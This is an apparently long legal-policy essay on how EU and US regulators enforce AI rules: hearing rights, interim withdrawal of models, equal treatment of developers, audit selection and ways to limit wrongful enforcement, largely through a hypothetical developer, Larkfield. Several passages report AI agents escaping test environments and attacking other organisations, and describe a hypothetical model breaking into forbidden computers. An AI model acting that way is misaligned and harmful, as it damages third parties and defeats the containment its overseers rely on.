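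This protects a rival that gave the Commission its own test results for comparison. But the twelve people who understand Larkfield's model best may be unable to check the most important evidence, and a small company will struggle to pay for outside experts.

Suppose the outside team gets access on day 5 and finds a rival's test report that it wants to show Larkfield's engineers. It has a week to ask for a version without the secrets, and asks on the last day, day 12. If the Commission wants to release information that the rival considers confidential, it must give the rival a week to object, until day 19. If the rival objects, the Commission can overrule it, but must then wait at least another week. The engineers would get the report on day 26 at the earliest, five days after a 21-day deadline for their reply.

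Larkfield can ask for an extension before the deadline passes, and a fair official would grant it in this case. The Commission must consider the right to be heard when it sets deadlines, but it may refuse an extension that would harm the investigation.

The European Commission explains in the regulation's preamble that it chose short written replies to keep proceedings efficient while respecting the right to be heard. Writing suits much of the evidence, since Larkfield can explain a faulty test log better on paper than in a speech. Keeping the replies short also prevents a large developer from delaying a case with thousands of pages of argument.

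From 12 March to 9 April, the Commission consulted the public on a draft implementing regulation for AI Act enforcement proceedings, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). During that period, the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) contrasted the broad powers of access to models with "tightly structured defence rights". Competition procedure supports that concern. A company accused of forming a cartel gets at least four weeks to reply in writing and can then ask for an oral hearing. A hearing officer independent of the officials running the case conducts the hearing and settles many disputes about access to the file.

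The AI regulation provides for neither an oral hearing nor a hearing officer. EU law doesn't give companies a general right to speak in person, so the lack of an oral hearing is probably lawful. It could still matter if the case depended on whether to believe the former engineer, because Larkfield would have no chance to question him. The lack of a hearing officer is worse, because the Commission itself decides how much of the file the developer may see. The Commission could appoint a hearing officer for AI cases without slowing them down much.

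The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Each information request, request for model access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, but the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. If Larkfield cut its testing in March 2027, a request in February 2032 would give the Commission until February 2037 to fine it. Few developers will still have the staff who ran a test ten years earlier, so Larkfield would be wise to keep its records.

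### Keeping a model off the market before the case opens

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must first make a "prima facie" finding that the developer broke the Act, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects.

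A prima facie finding requires much less than proof. In *La Cinq* (1992), a competition case, an EU court held that the Commission had been wrong to require a clear and flagrant breach before considering interim measures. Nine logged break-ins and an insider's letter might well be enough for a prima facie finding.

The phrase comes from competition law, but the Commission left out several of the safeguards there:

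| | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI regulation, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Serious and irreparable | Serious | Serious |
| When can the Commission act? | During proceedings | During proceedings | Before proceedings open |
| Must the order have an end date? | Yes, but the Commission can renew it | Yes, but the Commission can renew it | Not stated |

EU competition law gives a company a chance to reply before the European Commission imposes interim measures, though the Commission can cut the time to a week. When the Commission used this power against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, for the first time in 18 years, it sent its objections in June and ordered the measures in October. A dangerous AI model could do a great deal of harm in four months, so the Commission has good reason to want a quicker procedure. But it gives no reason for Article 5(3) in the preamble,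 and the article doesn't mention a hearing.

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone, including a developer under investigation, the right to be heard before the authorities take an individual measure that would harm them. Article 94 of the AI Act also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks. Under that regulation, a company gets at least ten working days to reply before officials take a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. If officials act first, they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

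The Commission must therefore hear the developer before acting, unless the case is urgent. But it can use Article 5(3) only in urgent cases, so it could argue that the exception always applies.

A case about an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, suggests that this argument is too broad. In 2008 EU governments kept the group on a list of terrorist organisations, with its funds frozen, and gave it their new evidence only when they announced the decision. The Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that they should have shown the group the evidence first. A first freeze can come without warning because the owner might move the money, but that reason no longer applied once the funds were frozen. Larkfield couldn't avoid a restriction on its model the way an owner can avoid a freeze by moving money, so the need for surprise would seldom justify skipping the hearing. The Commission would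 have to show that waiting would put people in danger. Even then, it could often give Larkfield 48 hours to respond.

There is also some doubt about whether Article 5(3) is valid. Under the EU treaties, the European Commission can use an implementing regulation to fill in the details of a law but not to add to it. The Commission based this regulation on two provisions of the AI Act, one about arrangements for evaluations and the other about arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order that keeps a model off the market before those proceedings begin is hard to fit under either provision.

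The Commission's best reply is that Article 5(3) only describes how the Commission will use Article 93 in an emergency and creates no new power. Article 101 supports this reading because it lets the Commission fine a developer for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim measures. If interim measures were a separate kind of order, ignoring one would carry no penalty. This reading also helps Larkfield, because the hearing rights in Article 94 apply to measures under Article 93. If the Commission adopts this reading, it should say so and put an end date in every order.

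### Can the investigator also be the judge?

*Menarini*, the Italian cartel case described earlier, is the main reason the Commission can lawfully impose a fine that probably counts as a criminal penalty. The European Court of Human Rights found by six votes to one that Menarini had received a fair trial, because two levels of Italian courts had the power to change the fine and had examined whether the competition authority's decision was well founded. The dissenting judge thought the Italian courts had been too unwilling to replace the authority's technical judgments with their own.

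That disagreement matters for AI because most cases will depend on technical judgments, such as whether Larkfield's testing was "adequate". Article 47 of the Charter guarantees a fair hearing before an independent court, and the Court of Justice has interpreted it strictly. In *KME* (2011), another cartel case, it said judges may not use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid an in-depth review of the facts and the law. If EU judges accept the Commission's test results without checking how it got them, they won't provide the review that made Menarini's fine acceptable.

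Court review also protects developers less against orders than against fines. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice can review every Commission decision but has "unlimited jurisdiction", the power to substitute its own figure, only for penalties. If the Commission takes Larkfield's model off the market, the judges can annul the order but can't replace it with a milder one, even though Larkfield might lose far more from a withdrawal than from a fine.

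Courts are also slow. Intel waited from 2009 until 2022 for the EU's General Court to annul a €1.06 billion competition fine. A developer can ask the court to suspend an order in the meantime, but it must usually show serious and irreparable harm, and financial loss rarely qualifies unless it threatens the company's survival. Larkfield could probably show this because it has only one product, but a developer with a trillion-euro parent company could not, however large its losses. Developers can seek damages for unlawful decisions separately.

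Article 48 of the Charter protects the presumption of innocence, which the Court of Justice applies to companies in competition cases. The Commission has to prove the breach with evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that it took place, and the company gets the benefit of any remaining doubt.

In *E.ON Energie* (2012), inspectors had sealed a door at the energy company's Munich offices in 2006. The next day the seal showed marks suggesting that someone had removed it, and the Commission later fined E.ON €38 million. The company blamed the marks on an outdated seal and a cleaning product. The Court of Justice agreed that E.ON was entitled to the benefit of the doubt, but upheld the fine because the Commission had proved the state of the seal and E.ON's explanations hadn't cast enough doubt on that proof. Larkfield would face the same problem with nine logged break-ins.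 It wouldn't have to prove its innocence, but it would need evidence of a fault in the exercises, because merely suggesting one wouldn't be enough.

The AI Act puts some of the burden of proof on developers that follow neither an approved code of practice nor an official standard. This is reasonable if it means only that they must keep evidence and explain it. But if a developer gives a plausible explanation and the Commission isn't sure whether to believe it, the presumption of innocence in Article 48 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights should prevent a fine.

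The presumption of innocence also restricts what officials may say. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France because senior officials had told a press conference that a man under arrest was involved in a murder. Cornelißen reports that in September 2026, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for AI developers to "get their house in order". This was probably lawful, because he didn't say that OpenAI had broken the Act, but it would be better for the Commission not to criticise companies whose conduct it may have to judge.

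### Inspecting the product as well as the model

Amendments from July 2026 gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems, which are the products people use, such as chatbots. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the office supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model (the trained software inside the system), as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including critical infrastructure.

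If Larkfield sells a chatbot built on its own model, the office can open an investigation under Article 75a when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. It can use most of its investigative powers earlier. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can ask why the office suspects Larkfield and check that force would not be arbitrary or excessive. But the judge can't see the office's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the office's decision was lawful, and its ruling may come after the inspection is over.

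Larkfield would receive preliminary findings before any decision that it had broken the rules. It would apparently have at least ten working days to reply, since Article 75d applies the same product safety rights as Article 94. PPC Land points out that the office could also charge Larkfield the full cost of the investigation if the decision went against it. This gives an innocent developer a strong reason to settle early if it isn't confident of proving its case.

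The office can impose daily payments to make a developer cooperate. The limit is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". The wording is unclear, but it presumably means 5% of an average day's turnover. For a company with turnover of €36.5 million a year, that is €5,000 a day. If it meant 5% of annual turnover, the company would owe a full year's turnover after 20 days, which could hardly be proportionate.

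Small companies have better protection as makers of systems than as makers of models. For most breaches involving a system, a small company's maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A company with turnover of €36.5 million could therefore be fined at most about €1.1 million. Article 101 has no such exception for models, so the same company could be fined up to €15 million, about 41% of its turnover. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate, and would presumably impose much less. But if one mistake affects both the model and the chatbot, the fine Larkfield could face depends heavily on which one the Commission pursues.

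### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission has so far mostly stayed at the first stage. It confirmed on 1 September that it had sent information requests to more than 30 developers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Not every developer received one. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the first use of the powers but did not name the recipients, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports.

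Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a careless reader into thinking a reply is optional. For AI systems, a developer may decline a simple request, though any answer it gives must be accurate. But for models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, and makes no exception for simple requests.

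The most serious inquiry concerns the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents on other organisations during the summer. Constantin reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The subjects Virkkunen listed include whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape. In November the Commission asked the two companies for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

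In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three organisations, including The Future Society, urge the Commission to move faster by following the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them, which would help innocent developers too.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

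The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry as a test of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a testing environment. The Commission has a good argument under Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have very little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. The companies can reply that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market, not to experimental ones.

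If the Commission wins that argument, it must still prove that the breach was intentional or negligent before it can fine the companies. They could say they relied on the wording of the exemption. EU courts give such defences little weight in competition cases. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that companies couldn't avoid a fine just because a lawyer had told them their conduct was legal. But cartel rules had been in force for decades by then, whereas the Commission had held its powers over AI models for only about three weeks when it sent its first requests in August. A request for stronger containment under Article 93 would be easier to defend than a fine, because the Commission wouldn't have to prove intent or negligence.

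## Must a regulator treat every developer alike?

In August 2026 the European Commission sent formal questions to some developers and not to others. A developer under scrutiny will often complain that a rival did the same thing without consequences. Suppose a larger company, Oxbow, sells a model that also broke into forbidden computers in nine of 500 exercises, but the regulator acts only against Larkfield. If Larkfield complains, it might be asking the regulator to apply the same rule, the same evidence threshold or the same sanction to both companies.

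The easiest demand to accept is that a regulator apply the same rule to every developer. If two weeks of testing is inadequate for Larkfield, it is inadequate for Oxbow too, unless one model needs more testing than the other.

Developers can reasonably demand the same evidence threshold for fines, because each deserves the same protection against undeserved blame. For precautions, the threshold F / (F + M) can differ between developers. Having more users may not change Oxbow's threshold, because it can raise F and M in the same proportion. But if those users are mostly hospitals that can't easily switch to another model, a mistaken withdrawal does relatively more harm, so the regulator should want stronger evidence. Larkfield can still insist that the regulator count harms the same way for both companies.

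Giving two developers the same sanction could mean fining them the same sum or the same share of turnover. A fixed fine that would ruin Larkfield might not deter Oxbow, so a fine meant to deter should usually increase with the company's size. Larkfield could still fairly complain if it received the maximum percentage and Oxbow received only a warning.

### Why a regulator has to choose

None of these demands would give every developer the same chance of an investigation, and no regulator has the resources to do that. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. If a full investigation took eight specialists a year, 40 people could complete five a year, provided they did nothing else.

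A regulator can fairly choose which developer to act against based on factors such as the danger of a model, the strength of the evidence or the number of users, but not to help a rival or silence a critic. A lottery is also fair because every company has the same chance of being picked, even though there is no reason for picking one over another. Letting an official pick on a whim is more worrying because it can hide a bad motive.

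A developer that broke the rules has only a weak complaint about the regulator's choice of whom to investigate, because it could have avoided the penalty by complying. An innocent developer has a stronger complaint. Suppose Larkfield and Oxbow both comply, and each investigation has an independent 5% chance of ending in a wrongful finding. If the regulator investigates Larkfield every year for ten years and Oxbow only once, Larkfield has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful finding, while Oxbow has a 5% chance. The developer investigated more often therefore faces a higher risk of wrongful enforcement, even if the regulator applies the same standard of proof to both.

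### A "class of one" in American law

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws", and courts apply a similar rule to the federal government through the Fifth. Most equal-protection cases concern groups, such as people of one race, but a single property owner brought the claim in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). Grace Olech and her husband asked their village to connect their home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement, a right to use a strip of their land, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet. The village relented after three months.

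Olech said the village was taking revenge for an earlier lawsuit she had won. The Court held that she didn't need to prove ill will. A single person can sue as a "class of one" if officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis. Justice Breyer agreed with the result only because Olech had alleged ill will. He worried that otherwise almost any faulty zoning decision could become a constitutional case.

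The U.S. Supreme Court limited the doctrine eight years later in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). Anup Engquist had lost her job at the department, and a jury found that officials had singled her out for arbitrary or malicious reasons. Six of the nine justices held that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims. They explained that Olech could point to a clear standard, the usual 15 feet, while decisions about staff depend on many subjective judgments. They compared such decisions to those of a traffic officer on a road where most drivers are speeding. The officer can't stop everyone, so a driver who gets a ticket can't complain merely that others didn't, though a driver ticketed because of race could.

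*Engquist* still allows class-of-one claims against regulators, but its reasoning makes most of them hard for developers to win. If a state accepted incident reports from Oxbow on day 15 but demanded Larkfield's by day 5, Larkfield could point to a clear standard, as Olech did. If the dispute were over whether testing was "adequate", or which company to investigate first, the regulator would look much more like the traffic officer. Larkfield would also have to rule out every conceivable rational basis for the difference. Mark and Scher therefore think that restrictions on releasing models are unlikely to raise equal-protection problems.

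Claims of selective prosecution are also hard to prove because the best place to find the evidence may be the government's own documents, which defendants can't easily obtain. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants facing crack cocaine charges said prosecutors had chosen them because they were black. The U.S. Supreme Court held that to win, they had to show both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. Even to see the government's documents on the subject, they first needed credible evidence that it could have prosecuted similar people of other races and had not. The Court found that they didn't have that evidence.

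*Armstrong* was a criminal case, but a court could easily defer similarly to a regulator's choice of civil cases. A developer has one advantage over the *Armstrong* defendants because it can test a rival's public model itself, but it may find it much harder to prove why officials ignored the result. Anthropic succeeded in California by using officials' own public statements to prove retaliation for its speech.

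### Laws that name a company

The US Constitution also forbids Congress to pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. TikTok cited this rule, among other arguments, when it challenged a 2024 law that named the company. The law required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app by 19 January 2025 or lose access to the American market.

The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected the challenge, holding on equal protection that Congress may single out a company if that suitably furthers an appropriate government interest. It contrasted the TikTok law with an earlier law aimed at a single media owner, who apparently differed from similar broadcasters only by an accident of timing. Congress had identified security risks specific to TikTok, and the company had negotiated with officials for more than two years. In some respects, TikTok had received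 more process than other companies would get under the law's general provisions.

The attainder claim depended on whether the law was a punishment. The judges considered whether it resembled punishments legislatures have imposed in the past, whether it served a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress had clearly intended to punish. TikTok compared the law to a confiscation and to a ban on practising a profession. The court answered that a forced sale is not a confiscation, and that TikTok could return to the market at any time after a sale. It described the law as a conventional way to remove a security risk, and left open whether companies can rely on the attainder ban at all. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but ruled only on free speech.

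By this reasoning, Congress could probably suspend Larkfield's model by name until it passed a specified test. A law that permanently banned Larkfield from AI because its managers had once cut testing short would look much more like a punishment. But the ban on attainders restricts legislatures, so it would do little to protect Larkfield from an agency's order.

### Equal treatment in the EU

Under EU law, discrimination can mean applying different rules to comparable situations or the same rule to different situations. This is how Miné, in *The challenges of defining discrimination*, summarises the Court of Justice's 1998 judgment in the *Brown* case. A regulator that demanded a 500-page safety report from both Larkfield, with twelve employees, and Oxbow, with thousands, might therefore be treating them unequally. It can defend treating developers differently, or alike, by giving an objective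 reason.

But a developer that broke the rules can't escape a penalty just because another offender did. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company couldn't avoid a penalty altogether on the ground that the Commission hadn't fined another trader. Cancelling Larkfield's fine because Oxbow had got away with a breach would leave two violations unpunished instead of one, so it would be better to investigate Oxbow.

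Larkfield could ask for that. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), anyone can report a breach by the maker of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. For the underlying models, the office has special channels for insiders and for companies that build on them. Larkfield could therefore complain about Oxbow's chatbot, but it has no dedicated channel for complaints about the model inside it.

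### Did other models have Anthropic's flaw?

Anthropic objected to the June 2026 order partly because rival models could find the same minor software flaws as Fable. Just Security wrote that it was unclear why the Commerce Department had chosen Anthropic, and noted speculation that the Pentagon's label had made the company a target.

This objection would probably fail as a class-of-one claim. The government could argue that Fable was unusually good at hacking, so bypassing its safeguards was more dangerous than bypassing a weaker model's. Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, not everything the technique might have enabled. Anthropic's best evidence would have been a demonstration that the same technique worked on an equally capable rival model.

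The objection is stronger as an argument about whether the order did any good, since attackers might have switched to a rival model. Suppose withdrawing a model would prevent $450 million of harm if the model is dangerous, and a mistaken withdrawal would cost $50 million. Withdrawal is then justified if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%. If attackers could do 80% of the same harm with a rival's model, withdrawal would prevent only $90 million of harm, and the threshold would rise to about 36%.

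Officials had reason to check other companies' models, since Amazon's chief executive had told them he was worried about those too. Just Security suggested that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps needed to fix it and the likelihood that other models were vulnerable. Outsiders could then have judged whether officials had treated Anthropic differently. If the letters are private, a developer can't find out whether its rivals have received one.

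### Why did only some developers get the Commission's letters?

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission left some developers out of its security requests because it had already been in close dialogue with them. The requests covered protection against model theft by people or other AI systems, access for outside evaluators, and what developers had done about those evaluators' recommendations.

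This is a good reason if the Commission already had the answers, since even a mild measure like a request for information would then waste time on both sides. The Commission could also sensibly put more questions to uncooperative companies. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger developers had been more hesitant to share information than some smaller ones.

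A developer can be fined for giving a false answer to a formal request, but the Act sets no such fine for a false answer in an informal conversation. If Oxbow has a Brussels office that talks to the Commission every week and Larkfield is too small to have one, Larkfield could face greater legal risk because it would have to answer more questions formally. The Commission could avoid this by offering every developer dialogue on the same terms and putting the most important questions to all of them formally.

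Dialogue hasn't protected everyone from formal questions, since OpenAI and Anthropic received them even after handing over documents voluntarily.

### Does signing the Code of Practice help?

Developers don't have to sign the Code of Practice, since they may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed it in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused because it thinks the code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the AI Act.

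The Commission says signing the code affects how closely it will watch a developer. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that they will benefit from "increased trust". Other developers must report their safety measures and are expected to explain how these satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code. They may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this and adds that a signatory may withdraw at any time.

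Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a regulator will treat a developer as compliant. The guidelines contrast the code with official technical standards, which create a legal presumption that a company complies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed and are now the subjects of the Commission's most serious inquiry. Signing may reduce a fine, but the guidelines refer to commitments a developer has "implemented", so a signature alone should not reduce it.

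Meta could object that the Commission is using the threat of extra scrutiny to make companies accept duties that the law doesn't impose. The Commission can reply that it is only asking Meta for information that signatories have already given. That is fair as long as the extra requests stop once Meta has given an equally detailed account. If they continue, they begin to look like a penalty for not signing. For the same reason, a developer that takes the same precautions as signatories should get the same reduction in any fine, even if it hasn't signed.

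The Commission also needs to keep checking signatories, because if signing reliably meant fewer evaluations, a developer that wanted to hide non-compliance would have a strong reason to sign.

### Are size and foreign ownership good reasons?

Size is a good reason for different treatment when it is related to the possible harm. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, about 10% of the population. In *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court dismissed Amazon's challenge to its designation as one of these platforms. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that the rules violated equal treatment and also lost, according to eucrim's case report *GC*. The court accepted that more than 83 million people were exposed to Zalando's platform. Zalando has appealed.

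Revenue is a weaker guide to danger than the number of users. Under California's $500 million threshold, a company that earns $499 million escapes the main duties even if its model is as dangerous as a larger company's. Revenue does show who can afford the paperwork, so low revenue is a sensible reason to exempt Larkfield from long reports, but a poor reason to leave a dangerous model online. Fixed thresholds also protect developers, because an official who must follow a number has less room to single out a company unfairly.

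Foreign ownership matters when the danger comes from the owner. The D.C. Circuit noted that American law has restricted foreign ownership of radio stations since 1912. In TikTok's case, the government had evidence that ByteDance had censored content in other countries at China's demand, but admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The court accepted the government's prediction that this could happen.

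That evidence could justify a precaution against an owner who might steal users' data or insert a hidden flaw, but it would not show whether the company had tested its model properly. Fining a developer because other companies from the same country had broken the rules would repeat the mistake of fining Larkfield for its choice of testing contractor. The precaution should also end if the foreign control ends, as the restriction on TikTok would have after a sale.

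A regulator can also affect mostly foreign companies without treating them unequally. Virkkunen said the Commission's letters had gone to companies across the world, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Questions about the most capable models will often go to American companies because many of those models are American.

### Random audits, published priorities and risk scores

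A regulator that can't investigate every developer can choose developers by lottery, announce which problems it will look for, or rank developers by how likely they seem to be breaking the rules. Suppose two of 40 developers are in breach, and the regulator can carry out eight full investigations a year, each of which uncovers any breach. Its risk score flags 90% of violators and 10% of compliant developers, like the test described earlier. The regulator investigates every developer the score flags and fills the remaining places by lottery.

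| Method | Chance of catching a violator | Chance of investigating a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | 20% | 20% |
| Risk score that violators can't predict | 91% | 16% |
| Risk score that never flags violators, because they have learned to beat it | 12% | 20% |
| Published priority: security only | 100% for security breaches, 0% for others | 100%, but only a short check |

The last row assumes that a check limited to security takes a fifth of the work, so the regulator can check all 40 developers.

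A regulator that uses a good risk score to choose which companies to investigate will catch far more violators than one that chooses by lottery, and will investigate slightly fewer innocent companies. But the score can become less accurate as developers learn which warning signs count and hide them. A regulator that mostly investigates companies with high scores will find most of its violations there, which makes the score look accurate even if it misses many other violations. And if the score counts complaints, an unpopular company may score highly without having done anything wrong.

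Random audits are hard to game and leave little room for favouritism, but they are a weak deterrent. With a 20% chance of a €15 million fine, a developer that cares only about money will break the rules if complying costs more than €3 million. The audits also burden small companies more, since a month of questions might occupy half of Larkfield's staff but hardly anyone at Oxbow.

A regulator that publishes its priorities treats companies alike within the chosen subject and gives them time to fix problems before enforcement begins, but developers may neglect rules outside those priorities. The AI Office seems likely to work partly this way. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the office was expected to begin with issues that are widespread among developers, such as safety and security.

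A mixture is probably best. The regulator could announce its priorities for the year, choose most of its eight full investigations by risk score and reserve two for a lottery among all developers. The lottery would give violators with low scores some reason to worry. It would also help the regulator estimate how common violations are, which it must know to interpret a positive test.

That estimate would improve slowly. If 5% of developers were in breach, 20 random audits over ten years would have about a 36% chance of missing all of them. A regulator whose random audits have found no breaches should therefore be slow to conclude that the industry is complying.

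## How can mistakes be made rarer and easier to undo?

A regulator will sometimes make mistakes, however it chooses which developers to investigate. Several safeguards could make these mistakes rarer or limit the damage they do before someone corrects them.

### Starting with the mildest measure

In the best-known proposal, *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that a regulator should begin with persuasion and get tougher only if the company doesn't cooperate. In their example, the later steps are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and permanent revocation. They draw the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. A company that starts cooperating gets milder treatment again.

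Escalation protects innocent developers, who can often clear up a misunderstanding before the regulator does anything drastic. It can also reduce missed violations. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that if an agency's only real power is to take a television station off the air, it will hardly ever dare to use it, so its threats are not very credible. An AI regulator that could only withdraw models would have the same problem with a developer that kept filing its incident reports two days late.

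The main drawback of negotiating first is delay. Even a company that intends to comply can save money this way, because every month of talks postpones the expense of complying. Ayres and Braithwaite would respond by raising penalties and inspecting more often. But Larkfield may be resisting because it is innocent. If the regulator treats every denial as defiance, it will punish the developers with the best defences most severely. The regulator should therefore escalate when it finds new evidence or when Larkfield withholds documents, not when Larkfield disputes the charge.

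Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* gives Australian nursing homes and transport safety as examples of the approach in use. The evidence on how well it works is mixed. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) reviewed 24 cases where researchers had directly assessed the approach. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six, and the results in the other ten were mixed or unclear. The review also warns that without training or guidance, inspectors may apply the approach inconsistently or favour some companies. Mascini's *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) also reports that gradual escalation has proved difficult in practice.

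Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a company that cares only about profit and expects to deal with the regulator only once. Most AI developers release one model after another, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. But a developer close to bankruptcy may not care about its next model, and if a model is attacking a hospital, the regulator doesn't have time to send a warning letter first.

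### Restricting only the suspected feature

A regulator can also make a mistake do less damage by restricting only the part of a product that worries it. In Larkfield's case, it could block the feature that lets the model run programs and leave customers free to use the model for writing or translation. Under the threshold formula, the regulator then needs less evidence, provided the block still prevents most of the harm.

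The regulator could choose the wrong feature. Larkfield's model might still write an attack program that a customer could run on another computer. If Larkfield had published the model's weights, a block on its own service would not affect copies that others had downloaded.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used a measure of this kind against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) describes how Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system once matched a Black woman to an entry describing "a white lady with blonde hair". The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, but its shops stayed open.

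A restriction also has to be technically possible. The June 2026 order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to cut off every user to comply. A call with Anthropic's engineers would probably have revealed this. Regulators should ask the developer which restrictions it can apply within hours, and have their own engineers check the answer, since the developer has an incentive to call effective restrictions impossible.

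### Orders that expire

Without an end date, a restriction can last because nobody gets round to lifting it. If it expires automatically, the regulator has to justify renewing it, and Larkfield doesn't have to persuade a busy official to lift it. Automatic expiry limits how long a wrongful restriction lasts, though it doesn't make the first decision more accurate.

American federal courts have used expiry dates for decades. If a judge issues a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side, it lapses after 14 days at most. With a good reason, the judge can extend it once for the same period, but a longer extension needs the other side's consent.

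The drawback of a time limit is that a dangerous model may return because the regulator ran out of time. A guilty developer could try to bring this about by handing over its test records just before the deadline. The law could therefore pause the time limit while a developer withholds something the regulator has properly requested. Renewals can also become a formality, so each one should require evidence that the danger still exists, not just the original evidence resubmitted.

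### A quick second opinion

An independent panel can reduce both kinds of error, because it may find a flaw in the regulator's tests or a danger that the regulator missed. Rasser's proposed 72-hour review, described earlier, is one example. Pilots can already get a similar review by appealing an emergency suspension to the National Transportation Safety Board.

The panel needs its own engineers, with access to the model and the logs. Otherwise it can only choose between the developer's experts and the regulator's, and will probably trust the regulator's. It also has to choose its tests carefully. Suppose the 500 exercises take two weeks, so the panel can run about 100 in three days. If the model breaks in 1.8% of the time, the rate in the original 500 (nine failures), there is a 16% chance that it won't break in during any of 100 new runs. The panel would learn more by reading the nine logs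 and repeating those exercises with clearer instructions.

Such a panel costs money even when there are no emergencies. If ten specialists cost €3 million a year and hear six cases in that time, each review costs €500,000. That is cheap compared with a mistaken withdrawal but expensive for a dispute about late paperwork, so the panel should review only serious restrictions. It may also be hard to find ten people who know these models well and have no ties to Larkfield, its rivals or the regulator.

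### Showing secret evidence to someone on the developer's side

When officials can't show their evidence to the developer, they can sometimes show it to a lawyer with a security clearance, who may spot a mistake that would otherwise lead to wrongful enforcement. Officials may also be more willing to act on secret intelligence if they know it won't spread, which could mean fewer missed violations.

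Britain has used lawyers called special advocates since 1997, at first in immigration cases involving national security. An advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person who can't see it. But after reading the evidence, the advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that people detained as terrorist suspects must still learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

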